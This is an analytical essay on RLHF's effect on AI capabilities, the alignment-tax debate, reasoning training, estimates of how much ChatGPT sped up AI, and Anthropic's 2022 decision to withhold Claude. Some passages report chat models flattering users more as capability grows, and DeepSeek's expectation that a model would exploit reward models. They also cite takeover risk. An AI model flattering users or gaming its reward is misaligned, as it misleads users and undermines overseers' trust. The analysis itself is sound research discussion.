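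The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 25% of them, the imitation-only model to 27%, and the RLHF model to 75% (69% with the mixed-in text). GPT-3's training data probably contained both the myths and the corrections, and RLHF may have taught the model which to repeat. Users benefit from this change even if the model learned no new facts.

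Standard tests were also a poor guide to what customers wanted. Contractors labeled about 18% of customers' requests as classification or question answering, and about 57% as brainstorming or open-ended writing.

### Larger models at Anthropic

In Anthropic's April 2022 study, Bai and colleagues averaged results on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. RLHF lowered the scores of small models. It raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no worked examples, but made little difference when it did. One would expect this if feedback taught the large models to recognise what kind of answer was wanted, which the examples also made clear.

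Two details of the experiment favoured the large models. The test listed the possible answers in the prompt, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. The human feedback also came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited models of that size best. In another experiment, training on human feedback might therefore have begun to help rather than hurt at a different model size.

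At first, the coding results look more like evidence of a new skill. The researchers applied ordinary RLHF, with almost no code in the feedback, to models they had already trained on Python code. The 52-billion-parameter model then solved more programming problems than before at every number of attempts from 1 to 100. If RLHF had only made the model more consistent, the improvement should have shrunk or disappeared by the hundredth attempt.

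But putting a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF. Bai and colleagues called their gains modest, and RLHF gave no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code. Askell and colleagues had already shown that developers could train the effect of a prompt into a model, so that users no longer had to supply it. For coding, RLHF may largely have been an expensive way to get the same effect.

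### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's scores on the multiple-choice sections of a range of exams before and after RLHF. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. GPT-3.5, its previous model, had also been post-trained but scored in the bottom 10% on a simulated bar exam where GPT-4 scored in the top 10%.

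OpenAI compared GPT-4 with and without RLHF only on multiple-choice questions. It tested only the RLHF model on essays and other written answers, where following instructions should matter most. OpenAI did credit post-training with making GPT-4 more factual and better behaved. Exam scores are also a poor guide to commercial value, for which Microsoft's launch of Bing Chat is better evidence.

OpenAI also reported that people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70% of prompts. Both models had received RLHF, so this comparison doesn't measure RLHF's effect.

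### Why the davinci models don't settle the question

Two models that OpenAI sold in 2022 seemed to offer a natural experiment. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written answers and model answers that raters had given 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* therefore called the newer one a "true" RLHF model. (Scale, a data-labelling company, had supplied some of OpenAI's contractors.)

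*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on nine kinds of language task, such as judging the sentiment of a review, and found little difference on most of them. On one set of laptop reviews, text-davinci-002 scored 86% and text-davinci-003 scored 84% with no examples in the prompt. With three examples, they scored 85% and 86%. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes answers more human-like without giving the model much new knowledge.

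This agrees with the GPT-4 result, but the study is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers tested text-davinci-002 on at most 1,000 questions from each dataset, but tested text-davinci-003 on every question. They also contradict themselves about one task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They rank text-davinci-003 best at this task when the prompt has no examples, but elsewhere say it is worse than text-davinci-002.

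A larger problem is that both models learned from human ratings. One copied the best-rated answers and the other trained against a reward model, so comparing them can't show what feedback as a whole contributed. OpenAI also didn't hold everything else constant. It wrote in its documentation that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so the newer one may have had better examples or more pretraining. Better data could have hidden a loss in performance from RLHF, and short classification tasks could have missed a gain in longer writing.

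A clean test would start from one base model and use the same prompts and raters for both methods. The comparison between InstructGPT and its imitation-only version comes closer to this, as does *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023). That paper reports training models both ways and testing how harmless their answers were, with GPT-4 as judge. RLHF cut the share of comparisons that the model lost to ChatGPT from 45% to 24% in English and from 37% to 29% in Chinese. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved behaviour more than knowledge.

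### The argument for a negative alignment tax

Some alignment researchers have treated these improvements as good news. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post from AE Studio, uses RLHF as its main example of a safety technique that companies had to adopt to stay competitive, whether or not they cared about catastrophic risk.

The post cites GPT-4 being "far more useful and far more aligned" than its base model as evidence against a positive tax. Usefulness did improve, but average exam scores barely changed, so the argument works only if "capability" includes being easy to use. That definition is reasonable for a company choosing a product, but someone worried about what skilled users could do with a model would want a narrower one.

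A commenter objected that the post treats two effects of RLHF as one. Raters reward both helpful and harmless answers, and training for helpfulness alone would probably produce a more capable product. On this view, refusals make the product less useful, and users do complain about them. AE Studio replied that refusals account for only a small part of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because training for helpfulness could account for most of the rest. Anthropic's early experiments support the commenter. Reward models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the harmless answer, and those trained only on harmlessness did equally badly at picking the helpful one.

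Another commenter pointed out that alignment work could improve today's products and still leave safe advanced AI harder to build than dangerous advanced AI. The post's defenders accepted this and conceded that RLHF probably won't work on much more advanced systems. They were arguing for techniques whose safety benefits are large enough to matter. RLHF's negative alignment tax explains why companies adopted it, but does not show that adopting it made advanced AI safer.

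### How closely safety scores track capability

Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability across 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. The score is the weighted sum on which the models differ most, and it accounts for about 71% of the variation in their results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed.

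| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, judged by a model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |

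Ren and colleagues' study included two alignment benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. The average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was 67.5%. They concluded that alignment benchmarks mostly measure capability and the computing power used in training.

This conclusion is fair for MT-Bench but a little strong for Chatbot Arena. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. Capability accounts for about 62% of the variation on MT-Bench, but only 39% on Chatbot Arena.

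The study also can't show whether RLHF made any model more capable, because it compares different finished models rather than one model at different stages of training. The InstructGPT results seem to contradict its findings, since raters preferred a small model to one more than 100 times its size. This is probably because only the smaller model had learned to follow instructions. All 26 chat models in the study had been through some such training, so those with stronger base models usually got higher ratings.

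The sycophancy result is more worrying for anyone who hoped that usefulness and safety would improve together, because more capable chat models flattered users more. Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation among base models, so human feedback may not explain it, even though people like agreement. Chat models were worse than base models at judging how likely their answers were to be right, with calibration errors 11.5% higher on average.

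### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

By 2024, reinforcement learning was raising test scores in a way that RLHF had not. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and that o1 solved 74%. OpenAI hasn't revealed whether the two share a base model. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 allows a cleaner comparison because it tracks one model, R1-Zero, through training. R1-Zero's score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during reinforcement learning, without human preference comparisons or prior supervised fine-tuning.

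The basic loop is the same as in RLHF. DeepSeek used a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same question, which avoids training an extra model to estimate how well each answer should do. In November 2024, Lambert and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used PPO itself for Tülu 3, replacing the reward model with a program that checked the answer. They named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

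Some of the same people worked on both methods. John Schulman, the lead author of the 2017 PPO paper, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. He and Jan Leike then helped write OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which people labelled individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. Two of their co-authors, Hunter Lightman and Karl Cobbe, later worked on o1. By then, labs also had software that ran across many processors to generate answers from a very large model, score them and update the model.

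The reward comes from a program that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs code against tests, rather than from a reward model, which predicts what people will like. Such programs can have loopholes, but they don't reward an answer for sounding right. DeepSeek avoided reward models when training R1-Zero because it expected the model to exploit them during a long training run. It did use them in the last stage of training R1, to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

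RLHF contributed engineering and experience to reasoning training, but not the reward signal that made it work. PPO came from research on games and simulated robots, and researchers had used automatic checks as rewards long before ChatGPT. Still, a lab that had spent two years making reinforcement learning stable on large language models had a better starting point than one that hadn't. People arguing about RLHF in 2022 and early 2023 focused on products and investment, and mostly overlooked that this experience could help labs develop reasoning training.

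### Whether reasoning training adds ability

Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve, which researchers call *sharpening*. For example, a model might solve one problem on half its attempts and a harder one on 5%, for an average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) of 27.5%. With 32 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the easy problem and has an 81% chance of solving the hard one, so its pass@32 is about 90%. If training raises its success rate to 95% on the easy problem but lowers it to zero on the hard one, pass@1 rises to 47.5% and pass@32 falls to 50%.

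In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in several families of open models. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when both had dozens or hundreds. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reproduced the effect with the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, in which the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) kept rising while the share solved within 32 attempts (pass@32) fell. The more problems a base model could solve in several attempts, the better it generally did after reinforcement learning, which also suggests that the training builds on abilities the base model already has.

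In 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by about 29. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the gain from them must have come from habits the model already had. They mostly failed to improve models from other families, so experiments on Qwen alone are a poor basis for generalising.

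Longer training may do more. Also in 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of problem that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got. It improved most on tasks the starting model did badly on. These results fit Lambert's view that post-training mostly draws out existing ability when it is light, but not when it is heavy. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the leading companies don't publish similar tests.

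In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, researchers trained models on mathematics and then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score by 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, by contrast, reinforcement learning caused most of the losses in reading comprehension and translation. The alignment tax in those experiments may therefore have come from their particular rewards and training settings, not from reinforcement learning as such.

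The distinction between adding ability and drawing it out matters less for long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 70% of the time, it will finish the whole task without an error less than once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 97% per step, it will succeed 54% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do a job it almost never finished before. Sharpening could also make a model more dangerous in this way, since a complicated attack or a long research project depends on getting many steps right in a row.

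## How much sooner AI advanced because of this work

In an exchange that began in January 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka tried to estimate how much RLHF and ChatGPT had sped up AI. Their estimates are guesses, but they argued in enough detail to show which assumptions they disagreed about.

### A few days or a few months

Christiano's lowest estimate covers his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. He added them in a footnote long after publishing his defence of RLHF, because readers were interpreting the defence in very different ways.

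Habryka based his estimate on ChatGPT itself, guessing that its effect equalled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He raised that estimate by half when the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, faster than any earlier consumer application.

Christiano at first found Habryka's $10 billion figure unreasonable, and doubted that ChatGPT had added that much even to OpenAI's valuation. But Habryka meant investment across the whole industry, including internal spending at Google and Microsoft, and he put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Once Christiano understood this, he said he would probably agree, though the two still disagreed about what effect the money had.

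| Step | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment as a share of the total | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Extra weight for money aimed at advanced AI | 3 to 5 times | None |
| Time gained from the extra investment alone | No separate figure | 1–2 weeks, or under a week if the money came in a single year |
| Time gained from releasing ChatGPT, all effects included | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |

A simple formula gives similar figures. Suppose that progress in a year is proportional to the money spent in it. Then:

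$$\text{weeks gained} = 52 \times \frac{\text{extra investment}}{\text{total investment}} \times m$$

Here $m$ is the extra weight given to money aimed at advanced AI. If $m$ is 1, an extra 2–5% brings AI forward by 1.0 to 2.6 weeks, close to Christiano's figure. If $m$ is between 3 and 5, it brings AI forward by 3 to 13 weeks, most of the way to Habryka's figure.

Habryka's estimate depends more on how much each dollar of new investment speeds up advanced AI than on the total invested. He thought much of the new money would go directly into building more general systems. He also thought a dollar spent on ordinary AI applications speeds up advanced AI perhaps a tenth as much as a dollar spent on that research, though he was hugely uncertain about the ratio. The rest of his estimate came from knock-on investment and a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

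These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka and Christiano disagreed even more about how much of its effect to credit to RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. He wrongly called it the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, since ChatGPT also ran on a stronger model from the GPT-3.5 series. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI trained it to talk directly to users and made it easy to try, and because the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come. He expected that a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, so on his view RLHF's share of those 1 to 4 weeks could be close to zero.

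Habryka replied that good example conversations are harder to produce than ratings, and that imitation makes it harder for developers to stop a chatbot from saying things it shouldn't. Embarrassing answers had been the biggest problem for earlier chatbots. This is a better argument than the one about GPT-3, because a large company may care more about a product's worst answers than its average ones. The davinci comparison can't show whether the argument is right, but Microsoft's Bing Chat soon provided a more relevant case.

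### Where the $10 billion came from

Habryka defended his figure by starting from total AI investment. He guessed that it varies by about 50% from year to year and that new products cause half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. For his figure to be right, ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of that, which he found plausible for the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano had complained that this way of assigning credit gives too much to everything. OpenAI's existence, Google's caution about scaling, good chips and Microsoft's willingness to invest all mattered too, and their effects can't add up to far more than the variation they are meant to explain. He later corrected himself in Habryka's favour. Independent effects combine through their squares, so a hundred causes that each move investment by $10 billion produce a typical swing of only $100 billion:

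$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high and guessed that the major companies would spend more like $50 billion between them. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, and each AI worker cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company would employ about 55,000 people on AI, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. But a lower total doesn't necessarily make ChatGPT less important. An extra $10 billion would be 20% of $50 billion, which by the formula above would bring AI forward by about ten weeks even with no extra weight.

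Investment data for 2023 partly support both sides. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI rose from about $3 billion in 2022 to about $25 billion in 2023, an increase large enough to include Habryka's $10 billion. But total private investment in AI fell, so some of the money probably came from other kinds of AI. If Habryka was right that money for general systems does most of the harm, however, the reduced investment in other kinds would offset little of it.

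ChatGPT didn't cause all of this increase. Jasper, a start-up that sold AI-written marketing copy, raised money at a valuation above $1 billion in October 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported that same month that Microsoft was in advanced talks to put more money into OpenAI. Microsoft announced the deal in January 2023, reportedly for $10 billion, but the whole sum can't be credited to ChatGPT because the talks predated it.

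GPT-4 came out 104 days, or about 15 weeks, after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most 15 weeks. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks then implies that more than half of this head start will last until dangerous AI arrives. That could happen if money and staff take a fixed time to arrive after the public first gets excited. But if investors respond to what the best models can do and earn, GPT-4 would have attracted much of the same money in March 2023, and most of the head start would disappear.

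Releasing a product three months early brings advanced AI forward by more than three months only if the release causes investment that would otherwise never have come. Some people argue that the effect is larger because investment, hiring and demand for chips each increase the others. But most of those later steps would have happened anyway, and moving each of them forward by three months moves the end of the chain forward by three months too. Habryka's fear of a worse race is a claim about additional investment. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the existing AI labs and would make regulation harder.

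### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano had expected someone to develop RLHF eventually. He told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (October 2023) that his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". His best example of someone who could have replaced him was John Schulman, whose team Christiano believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano expected Schulman would have found RLHF, or something equally good, without help.

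Habryka thought Schulman was a poor example because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up AI. Christiano doubted this, since Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman co-authored the InstructGPT paper, so what he did with an inherited method is weak evidence of what he would have done without it.

Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at companies with no link to Christiano's group. He said that in the roughly year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (it was actually two and a half years), no capabilities-focused rival had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. DeepMind is a partial counterexample because in September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences. But the paper's senior author, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language.

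People outside Christiano's circle also had the general idea. In 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues at MIT and Google trained chatbots with reinforcement learning on signs that users were enjoying a conversation. Making it work on a very large model was harder, and until ChatGPT most companies had little reason to spend money on it. Someone would very probably have done so within a year or two of seeing a popular chatbot, but it's much less clear that anyone would have done it by November 2022.

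Anyone who defends the research on safety grounds has trouble also arguing that others would have done it anyway. The researchers who told Habryka that their work might well not happen without them can't also say that its commercial effects would have come regardless. A commenter made a blunter version of this argument to Christiano, saying that his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF, and did harm if they wouldn't have.

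Christiano answered that doing things sooner is most of what anyone achieves in science. This answers the first half of the dilemma well, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. A method that arrives three years early gives both safety researchers and companies three extra years with it.

A new method can speed up safety research without speeding up products if companies have no use for it at first. Suppose that alignment researchers had RLHF from 2019, that it became commercially valuable in 2022, and that someone else would have developed it by then. Safety researchers would have had the method three years sooner, but products would not have advanced any faster. Christiano made a similar argument when he wrote that his team did the work before it was a big deal commercially, and that others would have done it once it mattered.

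The argument depends on safety researchers having made good use of those years, but Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work hadn't gone well on GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only on later models. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches suited to smaller models. This possibility reduces the benefit of the early start but not its downsides, and Christiano considered it the most compelling argument against his work having had much impact.

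### How much of the time would have been lost anyway?

Christiano also argued that speeding up AI now slows it down later, because researchers use up the easy improvements sooner and spending, already high, has less room to grow. He preferred that the training run for a transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because if it cost $1 billion, a company could suddenly spend ten times as much.

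Christiano told Patel in the 2023 interview that if the world slowed AI development by a year, about half of that delay, and perhaps two thirds, would later disappear. The same correction applies to a speed-up. If Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks doesn't already allow for it, the estimate shrinks to between 3 and 8 weeks. Christiano expected the correction to be larger than usual for RLHF, because a company can catch up quickly if it lacks only an idea, but not if it lacks chips or trained staff.

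The time at the end may also be worth more. In a comment on Conjecture's critique, Christiano gave an example in which speeding AI up by a year now brings dangerous AI closer by only half a year, because progress is half a year slower later. If later time is twice as valuable, the gain and the loss cancel. In general, the value of a year's speed-up is:

$$V = cv - 1$$

Here $c$ is the fraction of the year that comes back later, and $v$ is the value of later time relative to time now. With $c = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, the result is zero. With $c = 2/3$ and $v = 2$, it is $+1/3$, so speeding up AI would be good for safety.

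Christiano didn't go that far. He thought that faster progress had been good until around GPT-3 and bad afterwards, though less bad than it looked. If half the time lost to faster progress is regained later, then faster progress in 2023 was bad only if later time is worth less than twice as much as time in 2023. If two thirds is regained, later time must be worth less than one and a half times as much. Yet he also wrote that most of the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to the danger. The two views are compatible only if time has other important uses, such as preparing governments, or if some early safety work is much better than most. He admitted that he might later decide that faster progress in 2023 had been good.

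His view that GPT-3 was the turning point also complicates his defence. He did most of the research before GPT-3, when by his own account faster progress was harmless or even helpful. But ChatGPT came out more than two years after GPT-3, and most of the investment came after that.

The claim that slower progress later makes up for an early advance is questionable. A commenter who had studied trends in AI and other technologies replied that in his preliminary data a large advance didn't seem to slow the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which would mean that a head start lasts. His data set was small and his analysis informal, and most of the trends were still growing exponentially, so he might have missed a slowdown that comes once the easy improvements have run out.

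Even if safety work is far more useful late in AI development, early delay isn't necessarily bad. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several versions of the argument for speed, including one in which early safety work is almost useless. In that case, delay may be fine but gains little. Speeding up is beneficial only if the time lost early is regained later.

ChatGPT also gave people an earlier warning about advanced AI. Christiano told Patel that he was glad policy discussions were happening in 2023. He thought that without ChatGPT, GPT-4 or its successor might have drawn the same attention, leaving less time between the warning and the danger. If GPT-4 had been the warning, it would have come 15 weeks later. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, which would mean 11 to 14 more weeks of warning overall. Habryka's estimate of 8 to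 16 weeks would mean anywhere from 7 more weeks of warning to one week less. More warning helps only if people use it to prepare, and many companies responded to ChatGPT by building competitors.

### The small number of safety researchers

Christiano thought critics should expect only a small part of AI progress to come from safety research, because there are few safety researchers, they aren't trying to make progress quickly, and adding people to a field brings diminishing returns. He acknowledged that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation.

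His own estimates contradict it in his case. If 10,000 researchers contributed equally to AI progress, each would account for 0.01% of it. His estimate of a few tenths of a percent is about 30 times that. He also guessed that he was among the top 100 people speeding up AI, though not the top ten.

The complaint that Christiano took more seriously was that safety-motivated people had helped to scale up language models. They hadn't invented the technology. One commenter claimed that GPT had begun as an alignment strategy, but Christiano replied that ordinary researchers working on language at Google had introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT, and that Alec Radford's work on pretraining had nothing to do with alignment. The commenter looked into it and agreed.

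Habryka himself guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased total investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which supports Christiano on this point. If the safety-minded people who helped build GPT-3 brought it forward by even a few months, their effect on timing could easily be larger than RLHF's. Neither Christiano nor Habryka estimated that effect separately.

### When the work is worth the weeks

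To decide whether any of these figures matters, one has to compare the time lost with the risk removed. A simple rule is that the work pays if:

$$R > W \times h$$

Here $R$ is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, $W$ is the number of weeks by which the work brings dangerous AI closer, and $h$ is the risk that each lost week adds. Nobody knows $h$, so the table uses two made-up values, in which losing a year adds either 1 or 5 percentage points of risk. For the upper end of each estimate, it shows how much risk the work would have to remove to offset the risk it adds.

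| Estimate | Weeks | If a year adds 1 point | If a year adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, his own work in 2017–2020 | 0.6 | 0.01 points | 0.06 points |
| Christiano, all of ChatGPT | 4 | 0.08 points | 0.4 points |
| Habryka, half of ChatGPT's effect credited to RLHF | 8 | 0.15 points | 0.8 points |
| Habryka, all of ChatGPT | 16 | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |

RLHF was worth the lost time on all but the most pessimistic of these numbers if it made catastrophe even one percentage point less likely, but it was a loss on every row if it only made chatbots more polite. How many weeks it sped up AI therefore matters less than whether it helps at all with more dangerous systems. Christiano told Patel that alignment work significantly reduces the risk of an AI takeover before it speeds AI up by a year, but he gave no figure for RLHF.

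Both sides of the rule need the same baseline. If someone else would have developed RLHF in 2022, $R$ should include only the benefit of having it before then. Weighing all of RLHF's safety benefits against only the few weeks by which Christiano's team sped up AI progress would be a mistake.

The rule also assumes that risk depends on lost time. Conjecture compared each advance in capabilities to rolling a die that gets more loaded against humanity as systems improve. On this view, some of the danger comes from the advance itself, no matter when it happens. A rule about weeks also leaves out any advance that would otherwise never have happened.

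### Can alignment research lose more time than it is worth?

In the 2023 interview, Christiano made a much stronger claim. He said that if faster AI progress is bad only because it leaves less time for alignment research, then alignment research can't do more harm than good, since it would make no sense to stop the research to gain time for it.

This is right for alignment research as a whole, but not for every project. When a project brings dangerous AI a week closer, everyone else in the field loses a week of work. Suppose 20 people spend a year on a project, which is 1,040 person-weeks. If the field has 200 researchers when dangerous AI arrives, they lose 200 person-weeks, and the project is probably worth doing. If the field has grown to 2,000, they lose 2,000 person-weeks, nearly twice the work that went into the project. Counting person-weeks also understates the loss, because the lost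 week is the last one before dangerous AI arrives, when Christiano expected researchers to be most productive.

Christiano thought extra time would be useful for more than alignment research. When Patel asked him to imagine a ten-year pause in both capabilities and alignment research, he thought it would do a lot of good, because governments could debate rules and build institutions to enforce them. He also worried that reliable AI would help authoritarian rulers, who currently depend on large numbers of people to carry out their orders. He accepted that someone who thinks AI is harmful for reasons like these, apart from the risk of a takeover, could reasonably conclude that alignment research does more harm than good.

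Nate Soares of MIRI objected that counting person-years is misleading because some research needs many years in sequence. Each idea builds on the last, so hiring more people doesn't help. In his simplified example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, but the other 100 go to four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 years of the parallel work.

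Soares thought that observing the behaviour of existing models could mostly be done in parallel, while finding the right concepts for understanding minds mostly had to be done in sequence. By this standard, RLHF helped with the parallel work but, by speeding up AI, left less time for the sequential work, which was the scarcer kind of time. A commenter replied that theory can't get far without real systems to test it on, so some of the sequential work can't begin until capabilities have advanced. Christiano had similar reasons for building RLHF.

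In Soares's example, losing two years causes failure because he put the deadline just one year after the work would finish. Losing a few weeks would rarely change the outcome. Suppose the finishing date is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 20-year period around the deadline. Each lost week then lowers the chance of finishing in time by about 0.1 percentage points, the same as the higher value of $h$ in the table. Habryka's 8 weeks would lower it by about 0.8 points. The need for sequential work is therefore a reason to set $h$ fairly high, but it doesn't rule out every project that shortens the time available.

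### What has changed since 2023

No comparable estimate seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. One forum writer looked for the reason AI capabilities began improving faster around February or March 2024, and rejected RLHF because InstructGPT had come out two years earlier. That timing counts against a direct effect on what models can do, but not against an effect through investment, since the money that followed ChatGPT would have taken about that long to produce larger models.

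Better data on investment wouldn't settle the matter either, because it is very uncertain how many weeks sooner AI advances for a given amount of money. Part of the money pays for research into better algorithms, and according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, only a handful of people truly understand the significance of progress in AI software. In 2023 Christiano told Patel that one could argue that each doubling of research effort had made machine learning about four times as efficient. But he thought that growing supplies of chips had inflated this figure by repeatedly letting researchers work at new scales.

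Christiano now expects powerful AI much sooner than he did in 2023, when he gave extremely powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. In a second interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year, if nobody slows down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He called on the labs to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

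If he is right, the period between ChatGPT and dangerous AI may last about five years, which leaves less time for an early speed-up to be followed by a slowdown. A period that short would also make Soares's 25-year problems irrelevant to the dispute over RLHF, since human researchers wouldn't have solved them with or without the extra weeks. Christiano says the hope is now that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while it is being built. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working.

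## Holding back Claude in 2022

If ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI closer by a few weeks or months, keeping a similar chatbot private should have delayed advanced AI a little. Anthropic had built Claude months before ChatGPT came out but didn't open it to customers until March 2023. Waiting probably cost the company a lot of money. It is less clear whether it slowed anyone down, because OpenAI seems to have heard about Claude and hurried to release its own chatbot.

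### What Anthropic decided and the reasons it gave

Accounts differ slightly on when Anthropic trained the first version of Claude. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it did so in the spring of 2022. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, that the company finished training it that summer, about three months before ChatGPT. Both can be true if the training lasted a few months. Anthropic had about 50 employees at the time. Co-founder Ben Mann has recalled a version that people used in Slack, a workplace messaging service, so Claude was already a working assistant.

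In March 2023, Anthropic explained briefly that it had decided to use Claude for safety research "rather than public deployments", and that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between it and the best public systems was smaller. It gave this as an example of being thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities (those that match or exceed the best existing systems). Anthropic didn't mention lost revenue or an arms race in this explanation.

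Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He suspected that holding Claude back was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut". He was more confident by February 2026, when he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. NDTV reported that he called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said it had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He said Anthropic felt free to release its own chatbot once someone else had released one and the race had begun, "but probably the world gained a few months".

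Amodei's later version is more flattering, and he told it when Anthropic had customers and investors to impress. But he didn't invent the motive afterwards. In a Future of Life Institute podcast in March 2022, before the decision, he said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or try to build up excitement about giant models. Anthropic gave up something valuable, which Perrigo put at billions of dollars, but this is harder to count as a sacrifice because nobody in the summer of 2022 knew how popular a chatbot would become.

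### Whether it slowed the race

Keeping a model private slows a race only under these conditions:

- No rival is about to release something similar anyway.
- Rivals don't learn about the model, or don't react if they do.
- Releasing the model would have made rivals move faster.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have been close to launching a chatbot in the summer of 2022. *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story published by Daily Sabah, cites four people familiar with the matter who said that some OpenAI staff were working on a "super-assistant" while John Schulman was separately building a chat interface. OpenAI considered a March 2023 launch for an assistant, together with GPT-4. Anthropic therefore had several months in which its restraint could make a difference, although it couldn't have known this at the time.

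The weak point of holding Claude back was that news of its abilities could still leak. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion of *Core views*, one commenter said that it had leaked to OpenAI employees. The commenter's best guess was that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but they gave this only about a 30% chance because there were many other possible explanations.

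Later reporting supports part of the guess. The Atlantic wrote in November 2023 that word of Anthropic's chatbot had pushed OpenAI to launch its own. According to the Reuters story, rumours reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and Sam Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready immediately. One person remembered suddenly having two weeks to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

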